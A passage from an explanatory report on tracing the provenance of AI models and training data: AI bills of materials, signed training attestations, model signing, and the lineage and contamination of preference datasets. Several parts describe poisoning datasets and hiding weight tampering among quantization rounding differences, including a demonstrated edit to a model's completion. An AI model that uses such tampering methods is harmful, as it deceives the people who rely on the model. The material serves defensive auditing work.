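| Who wrote each answer, if several models did | No standard place | No standard place |
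| Prompts that the filter removed | No standard place | No standard place |

A careful developer could record nearly all of this in free text, but free text is hard to search. If a model used as a judge turns out to favour flattering answers, an auditor will want a list of every model tuned on its judgments. With SPDX, a program could find the datasets that link to the judge through `usesTool`, but the link wouldn't show whether the model had judged the answers, filtered the prompts or corrected the spelling.

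For Olmo 3's preference data, SPDX could record that Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B both generated answers. But it has no standard way to record that Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the rejected answers, so a reader might assume that Olmo 3 learned to imitate both models.

### How complete are AIBOMs in practice?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, produced AIBOMs for 97,940 models on the Hub, every one with more than 100 downloads. They used OWASP's AIBOM Generator, a program that reads a model's repository and writes a CycloneDX file. It also scores the file out of 100:

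Score = P × Σ (Fᵢ / Tᵢ) × Wᵢ

The sum covers five categories. For category i, F is the number of fields with an entry, T is the total number of fields, and W is the weight. P is a penalty for missing fields that the tool classifies as critical or important. Two or three missing critical fields lower the score by 10%, and four or more lower it by 20%. Five or more missing important fields lower it by another 5%.

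| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

These points add up to about 57, and the penalties reduce the mean to 54.31. Erfan and colleagues call this "moderately complete", which is generous. The required fields include the format's name and the file's serial number, so those 20 points show only that the generator works. Scores in the study range from about 46.6 to 68.7, and a model with the lowest observed result in every category would still get about 46.6. The average model scored about eight points more than the worst-documented one.

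About 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset, 25% gave any hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and 17% described technical limitations. AIBOMs for models with a linked research paper named a dataset 65% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report don't include the parent model, so the study doesn't show how often an AIBOM records lineage.

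Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. None of the 97,940 files had an entry for intended use, although many model cards on the Hub have a section with that title. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 had one that was more than placeholder text. The scoring formula counts a placeholder as a filled field, and would count a false statement too. A copied model card that names the wrong dataset therefore gets credit for naming one, while a card that leaves the field blank gets none. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 files by hand, but only to make sure that they had copied the generator's scores correctly.

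Ecma International notes that its bill-of-materials standard has no mechanism for verifying whether a bill is accurate or complete. An author's signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the author may have been wrong. Signatures are more useful when software records the inputs during training, as some signed AIBOM systems do.

### Who would ask for AIBOMs, and who would maintain them?

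The best argument for AIBOMs is that they save time in an emergency. If someone discovers that a popular preference dataset contains poisoned examples, a company with good records can look up which of its products depend on it. Without those records, it has to ask its suppliers, who may have to ask theirs. Friedman and Leiserson also make the economic argument that suppliers have more reason to choose models and data carefully when buyers can see where they came from.

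It is less clear that buyers want AIBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson point to the growing number of companies selling tools to make them, and to more than one major contractor that claims to use them already, possibly because it expects government requirements. This shows that suppliers expect demand, but not that customers read the documents. The 97,940 files in the completeness study aren't evidence of demand either, because the researchers generated all of them.

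Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts could start by requiring a vendor to keep an inventory of the models and datasets in its product and to answer questions about them. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of third-party software. Meanwhile, developers, buyers and government agencies would agree on a minimum set of fields, and a requirement for full AIBOMs would follow. If buyers demanded AIBOMs before that agreement, vendors might have to produce a different version for each customer.

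They concede that in the first stage customers would never see the inventory and would have to trust the vendor. Even so, with a contract like this, Cursor's business customers could have found out what Composer 2's base model was without anyone intercepting network traffic. Such contracts would help much less across the Hub as a whole. A hobbyist who uploads a merged model has no customers and signs no contracts, so a requirement would apply only once a company put the model in a product. By then, the one person who knows what went into the merge may be hard to reach.

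Another obstacle is that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps. CycloneDX's separate formulation files offer a compromise, since a developer could show an auditor how it trained a model without telling the public.

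CISA expects a new SBOM with every release and a revised one whenever the author learns something new. This is a heavy burden for online services that change constantly, but it should be lighter for open-weight models, because a published weight file stays the same. Still, if a base model's publisher later reveals which teacher model generated its training data, the AIBOMs of all its descendants are out of date. If they link to the parent's bill of materials, as in the CycloneDX example, only that file needs correcting, provided the parent's publisher corrects it and keeps it online.

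Software will have to do most of this work. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, a tool that builds SPDX files from the metadata inside common types of model file. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, which runs alongside the analysis and records software and models as they load. The paper reports that the system cut manual oversight by 63%, but the test took place in a simulated research environment, with a cancer-prediction model far simpler than a chatbot. It also reports that existing SBOM generators often give different results for the same input. A system like this could help a developer who installs it before training starts, but a tool used afterwards has only the files and the model card to work from.

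## Signed records made during training

If software observes a training run and records its input and output files, the record depends much less on the developer's memory and honesty. In the last section's example, a developer tuned a chat model with DPO on 60,000 prompts. The model's CycloneDX entry named a parent and a dataset, but the developer could have typed any names there. A signed training record ties the names to specific files.

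### How the record works

Before training starts, a program computes a hash of every input, usually with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same one. A reader with a copy of the parent model can therefore hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash to check whether the developer started from the same file.

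The training then has to run somewhere the developer can't interfere, since otherwise they could hash one dataset and train on another. A fixed program loads the hashed files, trains the model, hashes the new weights as soon as it finishes, and writes a statement linking the inputs to the outputs. In-toto, a framework for recording the steps in making software, has a format for this, with "materials" for the inputs and "products" for the outputs. For the example, with invented and shortened hashes, the core of the statement would be:

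```text
materials:
  open-7b-chat weights    sha256: 8c1f...
  preference-pairs-60k    sha256: 41d0...
  training settings       sha256: e97a...
  container image         sha256: 05bb...
products:
  helper-7b-dpo weights   sha256: c3e2...
```

The environment signs the statement with a private key, producing an attestation. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this text.

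A thief or a dishonest employee with access to the key could still sign a false statement without anyone noticing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to make this harder. The training job identifies itself to Sigstore, a signing service for software, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public transparency log. The log is a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only the root hash is left. Anyone can check that new entries extend an earlier version of the tree, and the check fails if somebody has altered or deleted an old entry. A company that watches the log will see every model signed in its name.

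To use the record, a reader hashes the downloaded weights, compares the result with the products, verifies the signature and looks up the log entry. These steps don't require trusting the developer, but the reader must trust the environment that wrote the statement. Google (2025) bases its guarantee for signed models on the same assumption, that "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

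An independent operator could run that environment. The alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect or change. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key rooted in the chip, so the reader has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator.

### AIBoMGen, Atlas and TAIBOM

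In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), an independent operator runs the training platform. Developers submit a model, a dataset and settings, but can't log in to the machine or run their own code. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container and hashes the inputs, the container and the outputs. It then signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX AIBOM. A single key signs everything, so whoever steals it can forge records for any model. Developers are also limited to training methods that the operator has approved.

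*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relies on trusted hardware, Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. It assumes that the cloud provider, the model hub and even the developer may be dishonest. Readers must still trust the chip and whoever runs the log and keeps the list of expected hashes. Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a reader can start from a finished model and work back through every recorded step. This matters a great deal for models derived from other derivatives. AIBoMGen doesn't link its records this way yet.

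*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) defines linked, signed and versioned records for datasets, code, settings and weights, but it doesn't include a training platform. The code records link to an ordinary SBOM, so when somebody finds a flaw in a software library, an auditor can list the models trained with it.

| | AIBoMGen | Atlas | TAIBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to trust | Platform operator and its key | Chip maker, log operator and verifiers | Dataset providers and signing authorities |
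| Measured cost | About 0.4 seconds per job | Under 8% more training time | None reported |
| Tested on | TensorFlow jobs of 13 to 231 seconds | Fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a model that ranks search results | No training test; comparison with other formats on four uses |

These tests were far from the scale of a modern chatbot. AIBoMGen's overhead stayed flat as training went from 5 to 100 passes over the data, but hashing time depends on file size, which more passes don't increase. A model with billions of parameters would take longer to hash, though probably still very little time compared with training it. The Atlas result is preliminary. A more serious gap is that developers train large models on many GPUs at once, while Spoczynski and colleagues say that attestation for GPUs remains difficult and leave training across several machines to future work.

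TAIBOM signs its dataset records, which Safronov and colleagues claim is an advantage over CycloneDX. But AIBoMGen puts dataset hashes in a signed CycloneDX file, so the weakness is in how people use the format. Safronov and colleagues also say that TAIBOM helps to detect poisoned data, meaning examples planted to make a model misbehave. It can detect changes made to a dataset after its provider signed it, but the hashes will still match if the poisoned examples were already there. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that AIBoMGen would miss such examples too.

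For datasets too large to sign in full, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing a sample of the blocks. This is weak protection against small changes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) gives the bound for a similar check on model weights. If someone alters m of N blocks and a verifier checks k at random, the chance of catching the change is at most km/N. With 10 altered blocks in a million, checking 10,000 gives at most a 10% chance. An attacker who knows which blocks are signed can alter only unsigned ones.

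### Model signing on public hubs

The signatures on public hubs today record much less. Most use a format described by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025), which lists the model's files with their hashes and applies one signature to the whole list. In the terms of the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), this is an integrity claim, which shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. A provenance claim, such as the in-toto statement above, also covers the process and inputs. The coalition, an industry group, says future releases of the OpenSSF software are intended to support provenance claims.

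NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature wouldn't reveal a change that an insider made between training and release. The signer also may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's illustration of the "Signed" badge, for example, shows Meta's Llama 3.1. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls this an "experimental feature". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle hub that automatically signs models with the uploader's identity.

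Hugging Face's documented security options for the Hub include no comparable feature. The Hub does support signed commits, and Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that these prove who authored a change to a repository. They would help someone who suspects an impostor, but a signed commit can contain an unsigned model of unknown origin.

Signatures are also useful only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that this checking is still manual. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automatic gate that would admit a model only after checking its attestations.

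#### Quantized copies

Because quantizing changes a model's hash, the developer's signature doesn't cover the quantized copies that many people run on their own computers. Whoever makes a copy can sign it, but they could also sign a tampered copy. Liu and Tsai propose that outsiders repeat the quantization and check that they get the same file, which takes far less computation than repeating the training.

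Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for such copies. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the process reliably. The source weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148, so secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. In a trial on eight files from four repositories, the information on the model cards was enough to reproduce only one. After Liu and Tsai added the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors.

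An attacker can hide changes to a model among small rounding differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model could pass as normal variation between computers. In a separate test, they altered a model so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical checks didn't flag the change, but an exact comparison would have caught it. For the types of file they tested, turning off the rounding shortcut made two different kinds of processor produce identical files, apart from one harmless exception in an older release. This caused almost no loss of quality, so it seems odd that it isn't already the default.

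### What a valid record leaves out

If the developer in the DPO example had used an unnamed commercial model to write all the answers the week before the run, then saved them as `preference-pairs-60k`, the training record would still be valid. It would prove that this exact file went into the run, but not who wrote the text in it, because the training software processes distilled answers like any other text. Spoczynski and colleagues expect Atlas to expose undeclared dependencies, but it can do so only if the work that used them also ran inside Atlas.

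The obvious remedy is to attest how the dataset was made as well. If one open-weight model writes the answers and another judges them, a controlled environment can hash both models and list them as materials, with the dataset as the product. This is harder with a commercial model behind an online service, because the developer has no weights to hash. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that providers sign each output and link it to a particular version of the model. A dataset could then include proof of its teacher model. But the proposal is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard, and a developer could hide the teacher by removing the signatures and keeping the text.

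A signed record doesn't show that the model is safe, either. The Coalition for Secure AI allows for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The signature identifies who reported the score, but the score's reliability still depends on the test and the tester's honesty. If a claim turns out to be false, the coalition says people should trust that signer less in future. This gives reputable companies a reason to be careful, but it won't deter someone who publishes under a new name each time. Safronov and colleagues also don't yet have a procedure for withdrawing attestations when a dataset is found to be poisoned after developers have built on it.

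### Ancestors without records

Nobody can make a training record after training has finished. The publisher of an old model can sign its weights now, which protects against later tampering but doesn't prove what went into them. If `open-7b-chat` has no record, the chain for the DPO model goes back only one step, to the hash of `open-7b-chat`.

Partial chains will be the normal case for years, since most models on the Hub don't name a parent. Of the 1.9 million models Jewitt and colleagues counted there, only 7.1% named a training dataset in their metadata. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that verification tools accept partial chains and keep whatever guarantees they can. This is sensible as long as the tool shows where the evidence ends. A plain "verified" badge on a model with one attested step and six unknown ones would mislead people.

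Someone can also create a gap deliberately, concealing a parent model by changing a few of its weights before the recorded training begins. The hash then matches no public model, and the record accurately lists an unknown file as the starting point. A cautious buyer can refuse models with unknown inputs, but anyone else has to rely on tests that compare the weights.

### Proving things about secret data

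Developers who won't publish their data can still publish its hash, which commits them to one exact file without revealing it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to companies that fine-tune a secret model for clients. The provider must publish a hash of the base model before it signs any fine-tuning contract, so it can't prepare a sabotaged version for a particular client. Clients hash their own training examples, and the checks on the training run start from the hashes of the model and the data.

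Atlas can encrypt models and run the training where the cloud provider can't read the data, while still producing a signed record for outsiders. Radanliev and colleagues designed their AIBOM for research on sensitive data such as health records. The AIBOM describes the source datasets and the conditions for access, and includes hashes of the model and the results. Outsiders can learn from it which data the researchers used and whom to ask for access.

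A more ambitious option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using such proofs to show that a developer fine-tuned a model on committed data and followed a stated policy. It treats trusted hardware as a complement for cases where the proofs require too much computation or are incomplete.

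All these methods can show that a developer used a particular secret dataset, but someone still has to read the data to find out whether a competitor's model wrote the answers. Even then, the text may not show it. An independent auditor could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and sign a claim about what they found. The public would have to trust the auditor, but the hash would prevent the developer from showing the auditor a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on. Cursor could have done this for Composer 2's training data without publishing any of it.

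## Where preference and instruction datasets come from

A signed training record doesn't show who wrote a dataset, so an investigator has to rely on papers, dataset cards and the data itself. The prompts and answers in an instruction dataset, which developers use for SFT, may come from different sources. A preference dataset also contains judgments, which can come from a third source.

Reusing part of a dataset usually carries over only the flaws in that part. For example, a project that keeps the old prompts but generates new answers and judgments inherits any test questions among the prompts, but not the old judge's biases.

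### Inside UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is one of the most widely reused preference datasets. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge because they wanted more preference data than open-source developers could afford to buy from human labellers.

UltraFeedback took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Two of them, TruthfulQA and FalseQA, test whether a model repeats common misconceptions or accepts false premises. ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, supplied 20,000 prompts, and UltraChat and Evol-Instruct supplied 10,000 each. The rest came from FLAN, a compilation of many older language tasks. Models had already written much of the text in UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, so the prompts from those two collections were partly model-generated before UltraFeedback collected any answers.

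For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. Each model also received a principle to follow in its answer, and GPT-4 had helped write most of these principles. Vicuna had been trained on ShareGPT, WizardLM on Evol-Instruct and UltraLM on UltraChat, and all three collections also supplied prompts. A Vicuna model may therefore have answered questions from its own training data.

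GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together and had to explain its ratings. In a separate request, it critiqued each answer and gave it an overall score. Because GPT-4 was also in the pool of 17 models, it would have graded one of its own answers on about 24% of the prompts.

To compare GPT-4 with people, three students judged 400 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and three other sets. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, roughly as often as the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Chance agreement was 33%, since ties were allowed. Many of these judgments must have been close calls that another judge would have made differently.

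### From four scores to one pair

UltraFeedback has four scored answers per prompt, but DPO needs pairs, so the answers have to be converted first. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the version used for Zephyr-7B-β, an early open chat model from Hugging Face. In that version, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one.

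Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, noticed that some of the preferred answers were very poor. GPT-4's critiques of these answers were harsh, but their overall score was 10, the maximum. The company narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. While it worked on a fix, it ranked answers by the average of their four separate ratings instead of the overall score, which changed the preferred answer in about half of the records.

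Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, otherwise following Zephyr's recipe. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, Notus scored 91.42% and Zephyr 90.60%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, they scored 7.30 and 7.34. Changing the winner in half of the records barely affected either result, so an auditor couldn't use these scores to tell which labels a model was trained on. The description "trained on UltraFeedback" wouldn't identify the labels either, because it applies to both models.

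Researchers are still making new versions of UltraFeedback. *MAPES* (November 2026) removes inconsistent and very long records and balances the rest, leaving 21,828 training pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the prompts but collects new answers and has a language model judge them. DPO on the original pairs raised a model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.037, on a scale from 0 to 1, while DPO on new pairs chosen by one method raised it by 0.137. The same new pairs were much worse than the originals for training a reward model, with a gain of 0.100 against 0.295.

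### Human labels

To build Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people chatted with a language model and chose the better of two replies. Its helpfulness portion has about 118,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts, mostly from ShareGPT, and people rated the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, HelpSteer3, has human preferences for more varied tasks and more languages. In all three datasets, "human-labelled" means that people judged answers written by models.

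Even the judgment of which answer is better may not be entirely human. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned HelpSteer2's ratings into preference pairs by averaging the scores. An answer could therefore win partly because it was longer or more complicated, even if its raters would have preferred the other one.

Other datasets don't use a judge. According to Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, `orca_dpo_pairs` was built on the assumption that an answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always better. The Olmo 3 team similarly assumed that answers from a larger Qwen3 model were better than those from a smaller one.

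| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Six earlier collections | 17 models | GPT-4's scores |
| HH-RLHF | People chatting with a model | Anthropic's models | People choose between two |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ShareGPT | Language models | People's ratings, which users of the data turn into pairs |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Several earlier coding datasets | Working code and a version with planted bugs | The working version always wins |

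### From UltraFeedback to Tulu and UltraMix

The Allen Institute's Tulu 3, released a year before Olmo 3, used a much larger preference mixture. Its public version has 272,898 pairs from at least seven datasets, including UltraFeedback. The pairs have no metadata about their quality or history, so tracing one means matching it against the earlier datasets.

The Tulu version of UltraFeedback has different answers from the original. In an experiment described in *Tulu 3* (2024), the team generated new answers and judgments for prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and another dataset. Models tuned on the new data did better than models tuned on the originals. The regenerated pairs would still contain any bad prompts from UltraFeedback, but not its bad GPT-4 scores.

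For another part of the mixture, with close to 20,000 pairs, the team altered the prompt and used the model's answer to the altered version as the rejected answer to the original. The rejected answer might be a good response to the altered prompt, but an auditor who saw only the finished pair could not know this.

Djuhera and colleagues compared the Tulu mixture with UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Code-Preference-Pairs and a mixture called ORPO. They tuned eight models on each dataset with the training settings held constant, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. They also had a language model label each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and used a reward model called FsfairX to score the answers. For two of the eight models, the average scores were:

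| Tuning data | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (SFT only) | | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 44,000 pairs | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| Tulu | 273,000 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

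The researchers built UltraMix by selecting records from the other five datasets. About 81% of its records come from Tulu. UltraMix produced the highest average for all eight models, although it is 30% smaller than the Tulu mixture.

The researchers first kept only pairs with well-written prompts and a preferred answer that FsfairX also scored higher, then removed the lower-scoring pairs and the duplicates. When this version did poorly on coding and instruction-following, they added more examples of the kinds that seemed to be missing. They reported results on the same benchmarks they had used to guide these changes, so the final scores are probably somewhat inflated.

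TruthfulQA is another problem because it is both one of the 14 benchmarks and a source of UltraFeedback's prompts. Without it, UltraMix still leads Tulu on the Llama model, but by 1.7 points instead of 2.1, so TruthfulQA contributed more to the lead than the average benchmark did.

Removing duplicates also discarded information about where the data came from. When Tulu and UltraFeedback had the same prompt, Djuhera and colleagues kept one copy because they considered the answers to differ mostly in style. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Tulu team's finding that new answers and judgments improved the results.

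### How often another judge disagrees

In four of the five datasets, FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one in 20% to 30% of pairs. The exception was Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected answer has a deliberate bug.

FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so it isn't an independent judge. That training should have made it more likely to agree with UltraFeedback's labels, and an independent judge might disagree with them more often. *Helpful or Safe?* tested 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model that had not been trained on UltraFeedback matched the labels 73.0% of the time, and a second general-purpose reward model matched them 74.6% of the time. The similar results suggest that the disagreement isn't specific to FsfairX.

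Djuhera and colleagues call these pairs misaligned, but a disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong. Some pairs contain nearly identical answers, and UltraFeedback sometimes gives the preferred and rejected answers the same score. The best evidence that the check is useful comes from HelpSteer3. After the researchers removed pairs on which FsfairX disagreed with the human label, the average score rose by 0.72 points on Llama and 0.37 on Qwen. These gains are small and could come from removing ambiguous pairs as well as mistakes.

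*Helpful or Safe?* also used a scorer for safety alone, which agreed with the UltraFeedback labels only 45.2% of the time. This is slightly worse than guessing and suggests that the response labelled as better was sometimes more helpful but less safe. The evidence is modest because many ordinary prompts raise no safety issue, and Cui and colleagues deliberately added no conversations about safety.

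### Tracing instruction datasets automatically

Reading papers one at a time is slow when a dataset may have dozens of ancestors. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, built a system of language-model agents to do it. They began with 83 popular datasets, and the system repeated these steps for each one:

1. It checks that the dataset exists on the Hub and hasn't already been processed. For the release date, it uses the upload date or the date of the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier.
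2. One agent reads the dataset's README file and looks for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents retrieve these documents and remove irrelevant material.
3. Tracing agents look for the datasets that went into the new one. They ignore datasets that the documents mention only as tests or comparisons. For each source, they record how the developer used it, the supporting evidence and how confident they are.
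4. Another agent merges duplicate findings and matches informal names to exact Hub identifiers. The system rejects a link if the supposed source is newer than the dataset, and sends uncertain cases to a person.
5. Each source joins the queue, and the process starts again. A branch ends when the system finds no earlier source or reaches a dataset from before 2020.

The 83 starting points led to 430 datasets and 971 links. The Allen Institute's instruction mixture for Tulu 3, for example, had 18 direct sources and ancestors up to eight hops back. Mathematics datasets averaged 2.92 hops in depth, compared with 1.05 for general ones, because developers keep rewriting and extending the same few collections of problems.

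The paper doesn't give an accuracy figure for the links, and at least one of its dates is wrong. It dates FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, to September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024. A mistake like this could make the system accept an impossible link or reject a real one. The system also can't find a source that the developer never mentioned, so the graph contains only declared evidence.

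### Duplicates and hidden test questions

When a developer combines several datasets, the same records can come from more than one of them. `open-instruct-v1` includes both Self-Instruct, an early dataset, and Alpaca, which the graph traces back to Self-Instruct. Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of `open-instruct-v1` was redundant, counting only records whose instruction, input and answer all matched exactly. Of the 83 datasets, 17 had redundancy above 1%. Counting reworded duplicates would raise these figures.

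Duplicates waste computing power and give some examples more weight than the developer intended. Inherited benchmark questions, a problem called contamination, do more damage because a model can score well by remembering the answers.

Caco-1.3M, a dataset for mathematical reasoning, contains 37.95% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. Its makers never listed Omni-MATH as a source, but the questions came through two other datasets, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, which contained 79.48% and 57.97% of the benchmark respectively. Checking only Caco's direct sources for the name "Omni-MATH" would have missed the overlap.

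UltraFeedback contains 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Its makers had openly listed TruthfulQA, but Argilla didn't know about it when it trained Notus, and later warned that its published TruthfulQA scores for Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. On the Hub, YodelJudo asked another model's publisher in *TruthfulQA contamination* whether that model was also contaminated, and pointed out that cleaned copies of the dataset existed. A cleaned copy would help only if the publisher retrained the model.

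A path in the graph doesn't prove contamination, since a developer may have removed the test questions along the way. For example, one path runs from the science benchmark TheoremQA through Open-Platypus and several other datasets to OmniThought-0528. Open-Platypus contains 70.59% of the benchmark, but OmniThought-0528 contains only 4.38%. The graph is most useful for deciding which datasets to search. The search can miss reworded questions, so a clean result on a suspicious path is worth checking further.

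### Missing preference and safety data

*Tracing the Roots* starts from 83 datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code and science. None is a preference dataset or a dedicated safety dataset, though some of the general mixtures may contain safety examples. UltraFeedback appears in the contamination results, but the study doesn't trace the families of preference data that teach models which answers to favour or when to refuse. Its findings therefore can't show how common redundancy and contamination are in preference or safety data.

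Adding preference datasets to the starting list wouldn't be enough to fill the gap, because the system can't record which model judged the data. It only links datasets to other datasets, so GPT-4 couldn't appear on the graph as UltraFeedback's judge. The five types of link cover rewriting questions, adding a teacher's reasoning, generating new examples, combining sources, and copying them directly, but not judging. If a description is too vague to classify, the system may assume direct copying.

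The same limitation affects what the study treats as an original source. Li and colleagues selected 31 datasets with no recorded source datasets to build a more varied collection of 570,000 prompts. One is called `GPT4-LLM-Cleaned`, and another has "Llama3" in its name. These two may not derive from earlier datasets, but models evidently helped write them.

Djuhera and colleagues measured how preference data affects a model's knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. A classifier rated 95% to 98% of the examples in each dataset as safe. The researchers left safety out of their selection rules because it had little connection with benchmark performance. Their results do not show whether such data makes a model safer.

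### How one set of labels reaches many models

Flawed labels spread most simply when people copy the dataset that contains them. Developers download a dataset, clean it, convert it to another format and upload it under a new name. Others add part of it to a mixture, and a model card may then name only the mixture. Correcting the original doesn't change the copies. Searching for them by name misses the renamed versions, and searching by hash misses the edited ones.

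Preference labels can also influence a new dataset without anyone copying the original records. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on UltraFeedback and human-labelled data that included Anthropic's. If a developer used UltraRM to rank new answers, the resulting dataset would contain entirely new text, but its rankings would partly reflect the preferences in UltraRM's training data.

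Similarly, FsfairX learned partly from UltraFeedback's labels and then helped to decide which records UltraMix kept from its five source datasets. UltraFeedback's labels therefore influenced the whole selection, although only about 4% of UltraMix's records come directly from UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF's human labels influenced the selection in the same way, but HH-RLHF was not one of the five datasets, so even a list of UltraMix's sources with accurate percentages would omit it.

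In experiments on Tulu 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, the team used a value model, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to earn. They got the best results by starting it with the weights of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 scores could therefore influence the finished model, even though Tulu 3's preference mixture had new answers and new labels.

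An auditor can look for copied records by comparing text, even after a dataset has been renamed several times. But when a reward model trained on one dataset scores another, the two may share no text. The auditor then needs to know which model did the scoring and what its developers trained it on.

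## The models that write, filter and judge training data

Neither the family trees built from the Hub's metadata nor Li and colleagues' graph of datasets has a way to show models that only scored or discarded text, as FsfairX did for UltraMix.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that searches public documents for these models too. It builds a graph in which each node is a model or dataset and each link describes how one shaped another. The researchers applied it to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3, and DR Tulu. DR Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, is a research assistant that searches the web and writes long answers with citations.

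### Deciding what counts

ModSleuth uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read the documents. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that deciding what counts as a dependency and working out which model a vague name refers to were now harder than the reading.

A dependency is direct if it affects the target model's weights or training data. Direct dependencies include the starting checkpoint, the models that wrote or filtered examples, and the software that turned scanned pages into text. The definition applies all the way up the chain, so if a developer trained a filter on some dataset, that dataset is a direct dependency of every model whose data went through the filter.

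An indirect dependency is something that influenced the developers' decisions but didn't enter training, such as a benchmark they used to choose between two recipes or a method they deliberately copied. Papers they only cite don't count. The line between direct and indirect dependencies is debatable, because decisions often change the data. For example, UltraMix's developers added coding examples after seeing poor benchmark results, but those benchmarks would be only indirect dependencies under this definition.

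One model can also do several jobs, so ModSleuth groups its links into operations, each covering one event in the making of a model. Each link has a plain-language description, a label such as `generated_by` or `filtered_by`, and supporting excerpts from the documents. These details are more informative than SPDX's `usesTool`, but none of the 13 listed labels is specifically for a judge, so an auditor looking for judges has to search the descriptions.

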